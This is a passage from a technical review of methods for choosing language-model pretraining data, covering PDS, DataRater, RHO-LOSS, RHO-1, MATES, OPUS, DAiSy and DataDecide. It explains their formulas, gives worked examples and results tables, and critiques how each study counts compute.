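where ∇ℓ(xₙ, θₜ) is the gradient of the loss on example n at step t. This looks like TracIn's sum of dot products, with the vector λ in place of the target gradient. PDS computes λ backwards from the end of training:

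λₜ = λₜ₊₁ + ∇J(θₜ) − ηHλₜ₊₁

Here η is the learning rate and H describes the curvature of the training loss. For a model with one parameter, a target gradient of 2 at every step, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, λ is 2 at the last step, 3 one step earlier and 3.5 the step before that. λ is larger at earlier steps because an early change to the parameter can lower the target loss at every later step. But λ never exceeds 4, because each further step of training undoes half of the change.

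Finding the exact weights would require many full training runs, so PDS uses a small model and then a cheap scorer:

1. Train a 160-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps and save five checkpoints.
2. From each checkpoint, train for 100 steps on a sample of 160,000 sequences, work backwards to find λ, and score the sequences. Average the five sets of scores.
3. Fine-tune a 125-million-parameter language model to predict these scores from the text.
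4. Use it to score the whole pool, add a little random noise for variety, and keep the top 40%.

The target was LIMA, a collection of 1,030 instructions and responses. Gu and colleagues selected 50 billion tokens from a pool of 125 billion and trained models of several sizes on them. Average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 43.2% with random selection to 45.0% at 160 million parameters, and from 49.3% to 51.0% at 1 billion. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on the selected data needed half the training compute to reach the final accuracy of the model trained on random data.

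That twofold speed-up doesn't count the compute used for selection, which Gu and colleagues put at about a ninth of the compute for the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter run. Including it lowers the speed-up to about 1.6 times. Their figure for running the scorer looks low, and the usual rule of two FLOPs per parameter per token would lower the speed-up to nearer 1.5 times.

Tests with the 160-million-parameter model show which parts of the method mattered:

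| Basis for the scores | Scorer's correlation with them | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | – | 43.2% |
| Influence functions | 0.32 | 43.0% |
| PDS, late checkpoints only | 0.48 | 43.4% |
| PDS, looking one step ahead | 0.54 | 44.6% |
| PDS, looking 100 steps ahead | 0.52 | 45.0% |

Looking 100 steps ahead instead of one added only 0.4 points, while using earlier checkpoints added 1.6. Replacing LIMA with ordinary Common Crawl text as the target reduced accuracy to 43.0%, no better than random selection. Even at its highest correlation, the scorer reproduced the ranking only roughly.

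Gu and colleagues also predicted the benefit of PDS for a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. They extrapolated from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, and the larger run would take about 70,000 times as much compute. On text from the DCLM training set, they predicted a loss of 2.838 with PDS and 2.851 without it. This gap of 0.013 is smaller than the 0.046 they predicted for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

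The fitted curves give both datasets the same lowest possible loss, 2.829. If these lowest losses actually differed by 0.013, the predicted gain could disappear or double. The predicted advantage also comes entirely from the term for model size, which was fitted to four model sizes. At 405 billion parameters, the term for the amount of data is slightly worse with PDS.

### Learning a scorer by differentiating through training

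PDS computes scores first and then trains a scorer to imitate them. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, train the scorer directly on its effect:

1. The scorer rates each sequence in a batch, and a softmax function turns the ratings into weights that add up to one.
2. A language model trains on the batch, with each sequence's gradient multiplied by its weight.
3. The program measures the model's loss on held-out text.
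4. It differentiates this loss back through the training steps to find how a change in each rating would have altered the loss, and adjusts the scorer accordingly.

The derivative in the last step is a metagradient. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂φᵢ = −ηwᵢ(g_T · gᵢ − m)

where L is the held-out loss, φᵢ and wᵢ are the rating and weight of sequence i, gᵢ is its gradient, g_T is the gradient of the held-out loss, and m is the weighted average of the dot products in the batch. Examples A, B and C from the earlier three-parameter model had dot products of 8, −5 and 0. With equal weights, m is 1 and the values in brackets are 7, −6 and −1. The scorer learns to rate A higher, B much lower and C slightly lower. C does no harm, but it takes up weight that A could use.

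Calian and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter scorer this way, using eight language models with 400 million parameters. They differentiated through two training steps, and going up to eight made little difference. The held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text, so the aim was to learn that dataset faster. They then trained new models, using the scorer to discard the lowest-rated text. Loss on held-out text from the Pile fell at every size, though by less in larger models:

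| Parameters | Ordinary training | With DataRater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 3.17 | 2.94 | 0.23 |
| 150 million | 2.69 | 2.52 | 0.17 |
| 400 million | 2.36 | 2.27 | 0.09 |
| 1 billion | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.05 |

DataRater's saving in compute seems to shrink as models grow, as does its advantage in loss. Interpolating between the ordinary models gives a rough estimate that using DataRater was equivalent to about 2.6 times the compute at 50 million parameters and about twice the compute at 400 million. The shrinking difference in loss wouldn't show this by itself, because loss becomes harder to reduce as models improve.

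DataRater's largest net compute saving for 1-billion-parameter models, on any dataset and measure, was 46.6%. This figure accounts for the compute used for scoring but not for training the scorer, which took another 58.4% of an ordinary run's compute. A developer who trained only one such model would therefore use about 12% more compute than without DataRater, and would save compute overall only from the second model on.

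The gains also depended on how dirty the dataset was. The best results came from discarding 75% of the Pile, 50% of an uncleaned version of C4, and 10% of C4 itself, where filtering helped little. Low-rated text included broken character encodings, scanning errors, long tables of numbers and private encryption keys. DataRater thus seems mainly to remove noise. PDS's pool was already fairly clean, which may explain why PDS gained nothing when its target was ordinary Common Crawl text.

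*Optimizing ML training with metagradient descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses metagradients without a scorer. According to Calian and colleagues, the method adjusts a separate number for each training example, and the paper uses it to select captioned images and instruction data. The numbers apply only to those examples, whereas a scorer can also rate new text.

### The case for steering with attribution

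Data attribution is the general name for estimating which training data produced a model's behavior. Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use it to discover rules for choosing data. Their argument has four steps:

1. The value of a document depends on what the model already knows, so a fixed idea of quality will sometimes be wrong.
2. Attribution can reveal these cases, because it measures contributions to a particular model.
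3. A ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it. An explanation of what the top documents have in common can be tested on other data.
4. If the explanation holds up, developers can build it into a cheap filter that needs no further attribution.

For example, attribution might suggest that pages with worked solutions help a model with arithmetic. A developer would then add such pages in a short trial, check that the model's other abilities didn't get worse, and train a classifier to find more of these pages.

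The third step understates what existing methods can do. Developers can already reuse a DsDm selection to train several models, and the PDS and DataRater scorers can score text they weren't trained on, though their scores come without explanations. An explanation could help a developer predict where a rule will fail, but nobody has shown that it leads to a better filter.

Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they propose a test that could prove them wrong. Researchers would derive a rule from one 10-billion-token dataset and use it to select text from another. Competing methods, such as perplexity filters and quality classifiers, would get the same total compute, so they could train on extra tokens with the compute that the attribution method used to discover its rule. The proposal fails if the rule can't beat these methods, which need less compute to select data.

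The DsDm, PDS and DataRater results don't show whether estimating a document's effect works better than using DCLM's classifier or FineWeb-Edu's, because none of these studies compares against either one. Mizrahi and colleagues' results imply a multiplier of about two for DCLM's classifier too, although relative to dirtier text. Running a fastText classifier also takes far less compute than computing gradients for a whole pool.

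### Effects of groups

DsDm and PDS give each example the same value regardless of which others the developer selects. Suppose that A and B in the four-example pool are near copies, so training on both gives a loss of 2.8 instead of 2.5. Fitting the weights to all six pairs now gives 1.3 for A, 1.4 for B, 1.45 for C and 1.85 for D. The developer still chooses A and B, expecting a loss of 2.7, but the actual loss is 2.8. Choosing A and C would have given 2.7.

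The near-perfect predictions on CIFAR-10 may not hold for selected subsets, because Ilyas and colleagues tested them on random ones. A selected subset may contain many more redundant examples. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in PDS. Similar documents get similar scores, so when one ranks near the top, the others usually do too. They suggest penalizing similarity but leave an efficient way of doing so to future work.

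Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning the Query Space*, handle overlap between documents by updating the scores after each choice. They subtract from each remaining document's score its embedding similarity to the document just chosen. Suppose three documents score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and the first has a similarity of 0.95 to the second and 0.1 to the third. After the first is chosen, the second document's score falls to −0.05 and the third's to 0.5, so the third is chosen next. The correction relies on documents with similar embeddings having similar effects on the model, which may not be true.

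Group effects can show up as near copies at the top of the ranking, or as a selected set whose actual loss is higher than the loss predicted by summing its documents' weights. A developer can test for them by removing near copies from the selection, filling the space with the next-best documents, and training a small model on each version. Matlin and colleagues' approach is less vulnerable to this problem because each trial of a rule measures the combined effect of all the documents the rule selects.

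### Unstable scores

Estimates can also change for reasons unrelated to the documents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, showed this with LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data. LESS first trains the model briefly on part of the pool. They tried six versions of that part, keeping the pool, target and scoring rule the same. Any two versions shared between 7% and 67% of their top 500 examples. Models trained on the selected data scored between 57.35 and 62.57 on a question-answering test, compared with 62.25 for training on the whole pool.

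Pretraining scores may be steadier, since they can draw on more data and longer runs, but researchers rarely report checking this. DsDm averages over four models, PDS over five checkpoints and DataRater over eight models, which should reduce the noise. A developer can measure the remaining noise by computing the scores twice, with different random seeds and training samples, and comparing the top-ranked documents. If the two lists barely overlap, whatever the top documents have in common may be due to noise. When a rule fails, Matlin and colleagues recommend retraining small models to find out whether the rule was wrong or the attribution behind it was inaccurate.

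### Moving to a larger model

All three methods have passed modest tests of whether scores from small models help train larger ones. The scores helped when moved from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters for DsDm, from 160 million to 1.7 billion for PDS, and from 400 million to 1 billion for DataRater. Matlin and colleagues also cite research that found consistent influence across model sizes. But Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential sequences changed from those with shared phrases to those with shared ideas between 810 million and 52 billion parameters.

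A proxy model can also be too small to detect much beyond surface patterns. When Gu and colleagues used one with 8.7 million parameters, PDS reached an accuracy of 44.0%, close to the 43.8% of DSIR, which only counts words and short phrases. Larger proxies gave better results, but their ratings were harder for the scorer to predict. A better estimate of a document's effect may therefore also require a larger scorer or more scored examples.

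If a selection method transfers poorly to larger models, its advantage over random text shrinks as models grow, as DataRater's did on the Pile. A developer can check for this by training models of at least three sizes on selected and random text and comparing both losses and compute multipliers. Matlin and colleagues' proposed test ends with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, so even a clear success would not show whether the method transfers to much larger models.

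## Choosing data while the model trains

A score computed before the main run can't reflect what the model has since learned, and Nishida and colleagues' results suggest that the most influential text changes over a run. *MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) measured how quickly such scores go out of date. It estimated the influence of the same documents on a target task at four points in the training of a one-billion-parameter model. The correlation between the scores at steps 10,000 and 40,000 was only 0.32, so an early score loses accuracy but keeps some of its value. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because the scores at step 10,000 matched those at step 30,000 (0.51) better than those at step 20,000 (0.41).

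Online selection avoids this problem by using the model being trained to score the next candidates. This scoring takes extra compute throughout the run, so the fresher scores have to improve the data enough to justify it.

### Reducible loss

The simplest online rule is to train on whatever the model currently predicts worst, but this favors noise such as random strings. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, corrected this by subtracting the loss of a reference model trained on held-out data:

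reducible loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss

Their method, RHO-LOSS, trains on the candidates with the highest reducible loss. Take three pieces of text:

| Text | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widely copied software license | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A list of random passwords | 9.5 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| An explanation of tides | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

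The current model already predicts the license well, and no model can learn to predict the passwords. The reference model has a lower loss than the current model on the explanation, which shows that the current model can still learn from it. Ranking by current loss alone would put the passwords first.

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Let D be the data the model has already seen, H the held-out data and x a candidate. The aim is to choose the x that makes H most probable after training:

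log p(H | D, x) = log p(H | D) + log p(x | D, H) − log p(x | D)

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The other two terms add up to the loss on x of a model trained on D, minus the loss on x of a model trained on both D and H. So x helps to predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help to predict x. H is therefore the target, so text on subjects missing from H tends to score low.

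Following the formula exactly would mean retraining the reference model as D grows. RHO-LOSS instead trains a small reference model once, on H alone. With this approximation, the reducible loss can be negative when the current model predicts a text better than the reference does. Late in a long run, a large model may predict most text better than its small reference, and the score is then a poor measure of what the model still has to learn.

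Scoring also takes a lot of compute. If the program scores ten candidates for each one it keeps, scoring takes 20 FLOPs per parameter for each token it trains on, compared with six for the training itself, so each step takes about 4.3 times the usual compute. The 2023 paper *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* also counts the reference model's pass over every candidate, but lists it separately because a smaller model can do it.

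CoLoR-Filter, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns the same idea into a score that a developer can compute before the main run:

1. Train a small model on ordinary text from the pool.
2. Continue training a copy of it on the target text.
3. Score each candidate by the first model's loss minus the second's.
4. Keep the highest-scoring candidates.

If the first model has a loss of 3.0 on a page and the second has a loss of 2.6, the page scores 0.4. A page of random characters scores about zero because training on the target doesn't help a model predict those characters. The score resembles the logarithm of DSIR's importance weight, but uses language models instead of word counts. It can be reused for many main runs, but it no longer depends on what the main model has learned.

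Scoring a token with two auxiliary models of 150 million parameters each takes a tenth of the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on that token. If the filter keeps one token in ten, scoring all the tokens takes as much compute as training on the ones it keeps.

### Selecting single tokens

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, applied reducible loss to individual tokens. They began by continuing to train TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens, which fell into four classes:

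| Loss during training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |
| Stayed high | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens showed a clear improvement. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of curated and synthetic mathematics, and used it to compute the reducible loss of every token in the web pages. The main model still processed each full page, but its training loss included only the 60% of tokens with the highest reducible loss.

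Average accuracy on nine mathematics tests rose from 21.6% with ordinary continued training to 38.1% with token selection. For Mistral 7B, which trained on 70% of the tokens, it rose from 55.8% to 66.2%. On two of the tests, both models matched the accuracy of ordinary continued training five to ten times faster. The reference model was as large as the main one and trained on its small dataset three times. The speed-up falls to roughly threefold or fourfold when the reference model's training and scoring are included.

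Most of the benefit came from the curated mathematics. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model, the best average on six of the tests rose from 21.5% to 24.8%, compared with 44.1% using the curated reference. The self-trained reference used a slightly different scoring rule, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The choice of tokens passed some of what the curated text contained to the main model, which never trained on that text directly.

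Fine-tuning also narrowed the differences. After both versions of each model had trained on 69,000 worked solutions that used software tools, the advantage of token selection was 6.2 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger.

In a more general test, Lin and colleagues continued training TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. Token selection improved results on 15 benchmarks by an average of 6.8%, and by over 10% on code and mathematics. The reference model here had trained on collections of instructions and answers, including the OpenHermes-2.5 set that DCLM's classifier uses. Both experiments started from a trained model, so they don't show what token selection does early in pretraining.

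Three later methods, MATES, OPUS and DAiSy, went back to choosing whole documents or sequences. They estimate how much each candidate would lower the loss on a target, instead of comparing two losses.

### Probing the model between stages

MATES divides training into stages of 10,000 steps. It uses random data for the first stage, then does the following before each new one:

1. Take a sample of held-out documents. For each, train a copy of the current model on that document for one step and measure how far the target loss falls.
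2. Fine-tune BERT-base, a small language model, to predict these falls from the text.
3. Use it to score the whole pool.
4. Draw 20% of the pool at random, favoring documents with high scores, and train on that for the next stage.

If the target loss is 3.200 before training on one document and 3.196 after, that document's influence is 0.004. Measuring the fall directly avoids estimating it from gradients, but it captures the effect of only one training step. The target was LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

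Yu and colleagues trained models on 25 billion tokens from C4 and included the compute for selection in each total:

| Method | Accuracy, 410M | Total FLOPs, 410M | Accuracy, 1B | Total FLOPs, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 6.35 × 10¹⁹ | 46.4% | 17.67 × 10¹⁹ |
| SemDeDup | 45.2% | 7.81 × 10¹⁹ | 47.1% | 19.13 × 10¹⁹ |
| DsDm | 44.9% | 10.72 × 10¹⁹ | 46.7% | 22.04 × 10¹⁹ |
| MATES | 45.8% | 8.11 × 10¹⁹ | 47.5% | 19.97 × 10¹⁹ |

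Selection took 21.7% of MATES's total compute for the smaller model and 11.5% for the larger one. The share falls because the BERT predictor does not grow with the main model. At one billion parameters, MATES matched the accuracy of random selection with about 43% of the compute.

Unlike MATES, SemDeDup doesn't update its scores during training. It only removes near copies, yet it achieved more than half of MATES's gain over random selection at both sizes. The published standard errors for the nine tasks imply a standard error of about 0.45 points in each average from the limited number of test questions alone. MATES's lead over random selection is therefore reasonably clear, but its lead over SemDeDup could be chance.

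### Scoring with the optimiser's step

*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to choose data at every training step. Earlier methods of this kind, such as GREATS, rank candidates by the dot product of their gradients with the target's. However, AdamW, a common optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the model's updates don't follow the raw gradients.

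This can reverse the ranking. In the earlier three-parameter example, A and C had dot products of 8 and 0. Suppose recent gradients have been six times as large for the second and third parameters as for the first. Dividing the second and third terms of each dot product by six gives A a score of 6 + 0 + 0.33 = 6.33 and C a score of 12 − 1 − 1 = 10, so C now ranks above A.

OPUS scores a candidate z by

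η u_z · g_T − η² u_z · G

where η is the learning rate, u_z is the candidate's gradient after the optimiser's rescaling, g_T is the target gradient, and G is the sum of the rescaled gradients already chosen for the batch. The second term penalises candidates that would push the model in the same direction as the rest of the batch. OPUS then draws half of the candidates at random, favoring high scores, so that errors in one estimate of the target gradient don't decide the whole batch.

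Two shortcuts make this practical. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two short lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs. OPUS works from these lists without building the full gradient. It then compresses the result by giving each entry a random sign, assigning it to one of 8,192 buckets and adding up each bucket. Dot products between the compressed gradients are correct on average. For the largest layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the compression shrinks each gradient about 1,250-fold.

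The target gradient comes from 30 million tokens of pool text that most resemble the benchmark questions. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on FineWeb and averaged their accuracy on ten benchmarks. Muon is a newer optimiser that rescales whole matrices of parameters together:

| Model and optimiser | Random, 30B tokens | OPUS, 30B tokens | Random, 60B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 774M, AdamW | 39.3% | 41.4% | 39.6% |
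| 774M, Muon | 39.7% | 40.3% | 40.1% |
| 1.5B, AdamW | 40.4% | 41.0% | 41.3% |
| 1.5B, Muon | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.3% |

GREATS did worse than random selection in three of the four settings, while OPUS did better in all four. That supports accounting for the optimiser, although the two methods also differ in other ways, such as how they choose the target text.

OPUS's main claim is that 30 billion tokens chosen by its method beat 200 billion ordinary ones. The detailed comparisons stop at 60 billion random tokens, and with AdamW the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on those did better than the one trained with OPUS. Like PreSelect's tenfold saving, the claim also makes selection look better because the 1.5-billion-parameter model's ordinary run used 133 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio.

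For the larger model with Muon, 1.2 of the 1.5 points gained come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to. The score on that test rose from 36.5% to 48.1%. Most of the other models in the comparison scored exactly 36.54%, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because they gave the same answer to every question. On the other nine benchmarks, the average rose only from 40.7% to 41.0%. With an ordinary target text, the model averaged 41.4% on those nine, so choosing the target text for its resemblance to the benchmarks has no apparent advantage when Winograd is excluded. The evidence is stronger for the smaller model with AdamW, where Winograd contributed only 0.2 of the 2.1 points. On six benchmarks that weren't used to choose the target text, OPUS raised the larger model's average from 38.1% to 40.1%.

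These comparisons give every method the same number of training tokens and leave out the compute used for scoring. Wang and colleagues put this overhead at 4.7% for the larger model, but it depends on the length of the training sequences. For each sequence it keeps, OPUS scores the first 512 tokens of two candidates. These 1,024 tokens are 4% of the smaller model's 24,576-token sequences, 17% of the larger model's 6,144-token sequences, and half of a 2,048-token sequence. Scoring a token takes less compute than training on it, but 4.7% still looks low for the larger model.

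### Training against the clock

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, had already shown how such overheads can erase a gain. They gave every method a fixed amount of time on one graphics processor. To keep differences between machines from affecting the measured time, they counted the steps in each run and multiplied that number by the time one step took on a reference machine.

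They also made sure every run finished its learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and much of the improvement comes then. If one method finishes after 10 hours and an ordinary run is planned for 20, comparing them at 10 hours measures the ordinary model before its final improvement. A fair test needs an ordinary run that is also planned to finish at 10 hours.

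They trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT on C4 with RHO-LOSS and with selective backprop, which favors examples with high current loss. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks:

| Method | GLUE after 6 hours | GLUE after 24 hours | Held-out loss after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1 | 78.3 | 2.10 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 77.9 | 2.18 |
| RHO-LOSS | 75.7 | 77.8 | 2.16 |

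Neither method improved held-out loss on C4, on a mixture of books and Wikipedia, or on MiniPile, a varied collection. This was true even though the totals left out training the reference model and scoring the data with it, since developers could reuse that work.

Kaddour and colleagues then repeated a 12-hour test without counting the time spent on selection, and the selected data were still hardly better than random data. RHO-LOSS had a slightly better held-out loss than ordinary training (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower GLUE score (77.2 against 77.8). With selection time counted, it would have taken about 5.3 times as long. Selective backprop made almost no difference.

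The choice of target may partly explain the negative result. Kaddour and colleagues trained the reference model on held-out data, not on a separate collection of better text, and ordinary training already samples what such a target contains. PDS had the same problem when its target was ordinary web text, and Rho-1 depended heavily on its curated reference. The result is strong evidence against using RHO-LOSS to learn a dataset faster, but weaker evidence against using online selection to steer a model towards a different target. It also comes from one small model and runs of at most a day.

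### Learning the scores from ordinary training

Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, cite that result and report processor time as well as tokens. Their method avoids running the main model on documents that it will reject:

1. Before training, compute an embedding for every document.
2. At each step, take a window of candidates several times larger than the batch. Score each by the dot product of its embedding with a list of weights, and train on the highest-scoring documents.
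3. On every fourth step, use the gradients from normal training to measure how much each selected document helps with the target.
4. Every ten steps, refit the weights by linear regression, so that they predict the latest measurements.

The regression uses the documents' ranks, because a single extreme measurement could otherwise distort it. DAiSy measures only the documents it has selected, so its measurements can't directly show when it is rating a kind of text too low.

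Fan and Jaggi trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb. The target was the training questions of five benchmarks. They compared DAiSy with a fixed score, the similarity between a document's embedding and the average embedding of the target. For the larger model, the results were:

| Selection | Accuracy on the five targets | Accuracy on three other benchmarks | Loss on ordinary web text |
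|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 38.9% | 2.59 |
| DAiSy, 4× window | 58.8% | 41.7% | 2.71 |
| DAiSy, 16× window | 61.2% | 41.3% | 2.88 |
| DAiSy, 64× window | 63.1% | 39.1% | 2.99 |
| Fixed similarity, 64× window | 60.7% | 37.1% | 3.02 |

Larger windows make selection stricter. As the window grew, results on the target benchmarks kept improving, but most of the gain on the other three benchmarks disappeared. With the largest window, the 720-million-parameter model predicted ordinary web text worse (2.99) than the 124-million-parameter model trained without selection (2.89).

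DAiSy brought no clear improvement when the target was a sample of ordinary FineWeb pages. When the target was high-scoring FineWeb-Edu pages, the larger model's average on all eight benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.1%. Training on FineWeb-Edu without online selection gave 52.2%, so filtering in advance with a fixed classifier achieved about three-quarters of the gain, and online selection added 0.9 points. Fan and Jaggi trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of that 0.9-point difference is due to chance.

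The comparison with fixed similarity doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the scores, because DAiSy also learns from gradients. A test on a pool of only 10 billion tokens gives more direct evidence. A version that relied mainly on recent measurements did better than one that gave older measurements more weight, which kept choosing documents the model had already learned.

DAiSy can also draw too heavily on one part of an uneven pool. In one test, the pool covered six languages and the target had exam questions in all six. With a 16× window, DAiSy drew about 80% of its tokens from Chinese text, which made up half of the pool, and loss on the German questions was higher than with no selection. A developer can catch this by tracking the languages and subjects of the selected text during the run.

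#### The processor time

For the smaller model, an ordinary run took 28.8 GPU-hours and DAiSy took 33.7 with a 4× window. For the larger model, the ordinary run took 116.6 GPU-hours and DAiSy took 123.5. DAiSy matched the ordinary run's final loss on the target benchmarks with 7.6 times fewer tokens for the smaller model and 4.7 times fewer for the larger.

The published GPU-hours equal the time per step multiplied by the number of steps and processors, so they exclude the time spent computing embeddings. The embedding model is about as large as the smaller language model without its vocabulary layer. If it reads every candidate in full, a 4× window adds roughly 80% to the smaller model's training compute and 16% to the larger one's. Counting this compute reduces the saving to a little under fourfold for both. With a 64× window, the embeddings would take about 13 times as much compute as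 training the smaller model. A developer who reuses the embeddings for many runs, or embeds only the start of each document, would need less compute per run.

Fan and Jaggi also ran OPUS and MATES on the smaller model. On their 2,048-token sequences, OPUS took 4.35 times as long per step as ordinary training, and 7.27 times as long when it selected whole documents. Selection took 56% of MATES's processor time. After 28.8 GPU-hours, ordinary training had a target loss of 3.52, compared with 3.57 for MATES and 3.63 for OPUS.

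This test is harsher than the one Kaddour and colleagues recommend. After 28.8 GPU-hours, OPUS had completed only about 39,000 of its planned 256,000 steps, so its learning rate had hardly begun to fall. MATES was also partway through its schedule, while the ordinary run had finished. The comparison would be fair if all three schedules ended at 28.8 GPU-hours, and the gap might then be smaller or disappear.

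### Do the 2026 methods pass, and at what size?

DAiSy comes closest to passing Kaddour and colleagues' test. With a 4× window, its estimated saving remains after the embeddings are counted, but only if success means lower loss on the chosen target. OPUS has not passed the test, because its own comparisons use equal numbers of training tokens and Fan and Jaggi's comparisons stop OPUS early.

All of this evidence comes from small models. The largest trained from scratch have 720 million parameters for DAiSy, 1 billion for MATES and 1.5 billion for OPUS, and were trained on at most 33.6 billion tokens. MATES and DAiSy use a smaller share of the compute as the main model grows, because their scorers can stay the same size. How the benefit changes with model size is less clear. Between 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, OPUS's gain over random selection fell from 2.1 to 0.7 points with AdamW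 and rose from 0.5 to 1.5 with Muon, mostly because of the Winograd test.

Wang and colleagues also used OPUS to continue training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on scientific text. Training on half a billion selected tokens gave better results than training on 3 billion unselected ones. This model is larger, but selection has a narrower target when adapting a model to one subject than in general pretraining.

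*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes the largest project to use OPUS. The developers enlarged a smaller model in stages to build a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. They used OPUS only at the 5-billion-parameter stage and scored candidates once every ten training steps to reduce the overhead. Scoring still slowed the run noticeably, partly because the program had to keep switching the model between training and scoring.

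## Comparing candidate datasets with small training runs

A good score for each document doesn't guarantee a good training set, so teams also compare whole data recipes. A recipe is the complete set of choices that produces a training set, including its sources, deduplication, filters and mixing weights. A team trains a small proxy model on each recipe, then uses the recipe whose proxy performs best to train the large model. This assumes that the recipes would rank in the same order for large models as for small ones. Teams rarely test this assumption because they train only one large model.

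### How often small runs pick the better recipe

To check the assumption, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained the large models too. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The recipes included web datasets such as C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, some with stricter or looser quality filters. Other recipes removed code, mathematics or Reddit posts from Dolma, a varied open collection, or mixed Dolma with DCLM. Each model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours.

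They judged predictions by decision accuracy. Let y be a recipe's score with the large model and ŷ its predicted score. Then

decision accuracy = (pairs A, B where ŷ_A − ŷ_B has the same sign as y_A − y_B) / (all pairs)

Here is a made-up set of three recipes:

| Recipe | Small model's accuracy | Large model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.0% | 52.0% |
| B | 38.6% | 50.5% |
| C | 36.1% | 47.0% |

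The small models correctly rank A and B above C but wrongly rank B above A. They order two of the three pairs correctly, so decision accuracy is 67%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. The team would choose B and lose 1.5 points. Decision accuracy does not measure the size of that loss, and would still be 67% if the large model had scored 62% with A.

In DataDecide, y is the average accuracy of three one-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Averaging matters because the accuracy of runs on the same recipe could have a standard deviation of up to two points on most tasks.

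Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80%. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so the ranking was wrong for about 60 of them. Most of these were probably pairs of similar recipes, where picking the worse one makes little difference.

The 6ND rule shows how much compute a team would need to test all 25 recipes once:

| Proxy parameters | Tokens | Compute for one proxy, as a share of a 1B run | Compute for 25 proxies |
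|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 billion | 0.008% | 0.2% |
| 60 million | 5.7 billion | 0.3% | 7% |
| 150 million | 15 billion | 1.9% | 48% |
| 530 million | 53 billion | 24% | 600% |

Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by about the same amount. A larger model stopped partway through training predicted the ranking as well as a smaller one that had finished training with the same compute. All the recipes were compared at the same stage of training, which avoids the problem Kaddour and colleagues had warned about, comparing a finished run with an unfinished one.

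### Extrapolating from several sizes

A ranking at one size can't reveal that one recipe will overtake another as compute grows. Suppose that C is compute, measured in multiples of a small run, and that the losses with two recipes are

X: 2.5 + 0.5/C^0.2  Y: 2.4 + 0.7/C^0.2

In the small run, recipe X has a loss of 3.0 and recipe Y has a loss of 3.1. Their losses are equal at 32 times the compute, and at 1,000 times the compute Y has the lower loss, 2.58 against 2.63. A team could, in principle, predict this reversal by training models of several sizes on each recipe and fitting a curve to the losses.

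Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method. The standard version fits two curves for each recipe, one from compute to loss and one from loss to accuracy:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The second curve is S-shaped because accuracy starts near chance, rises as loss falls, and then levels off. The other versions removed the constant E, treated parameters and tokens separately, predicted accuracy directly from compute, left out early checkpoints, or added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy.

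None of the eight versions gave better decisions than ranking the recipes at a single size with the same compute. When the curves were fitted to every model size below one billion parameters, the standard version's accuracy predictions were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and the best version's by 2.6. Errors of that size can easily reverse the ranking of two similar recipes. The worst version, which treated parameters and tokens separately, was off by 65 points because every model had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, which made the two effects almost impossible to separate.

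The fitted methods also have to divide their compute among models of several sizes, while the single-size method can use all of it on the most informative size. The single-size method's success suggests that recipes seldom swap ranks between 150 million and one billion parameters. The measured curves often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues could not easily separate real crossings from benchmark noise.

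### Choosing what to measure

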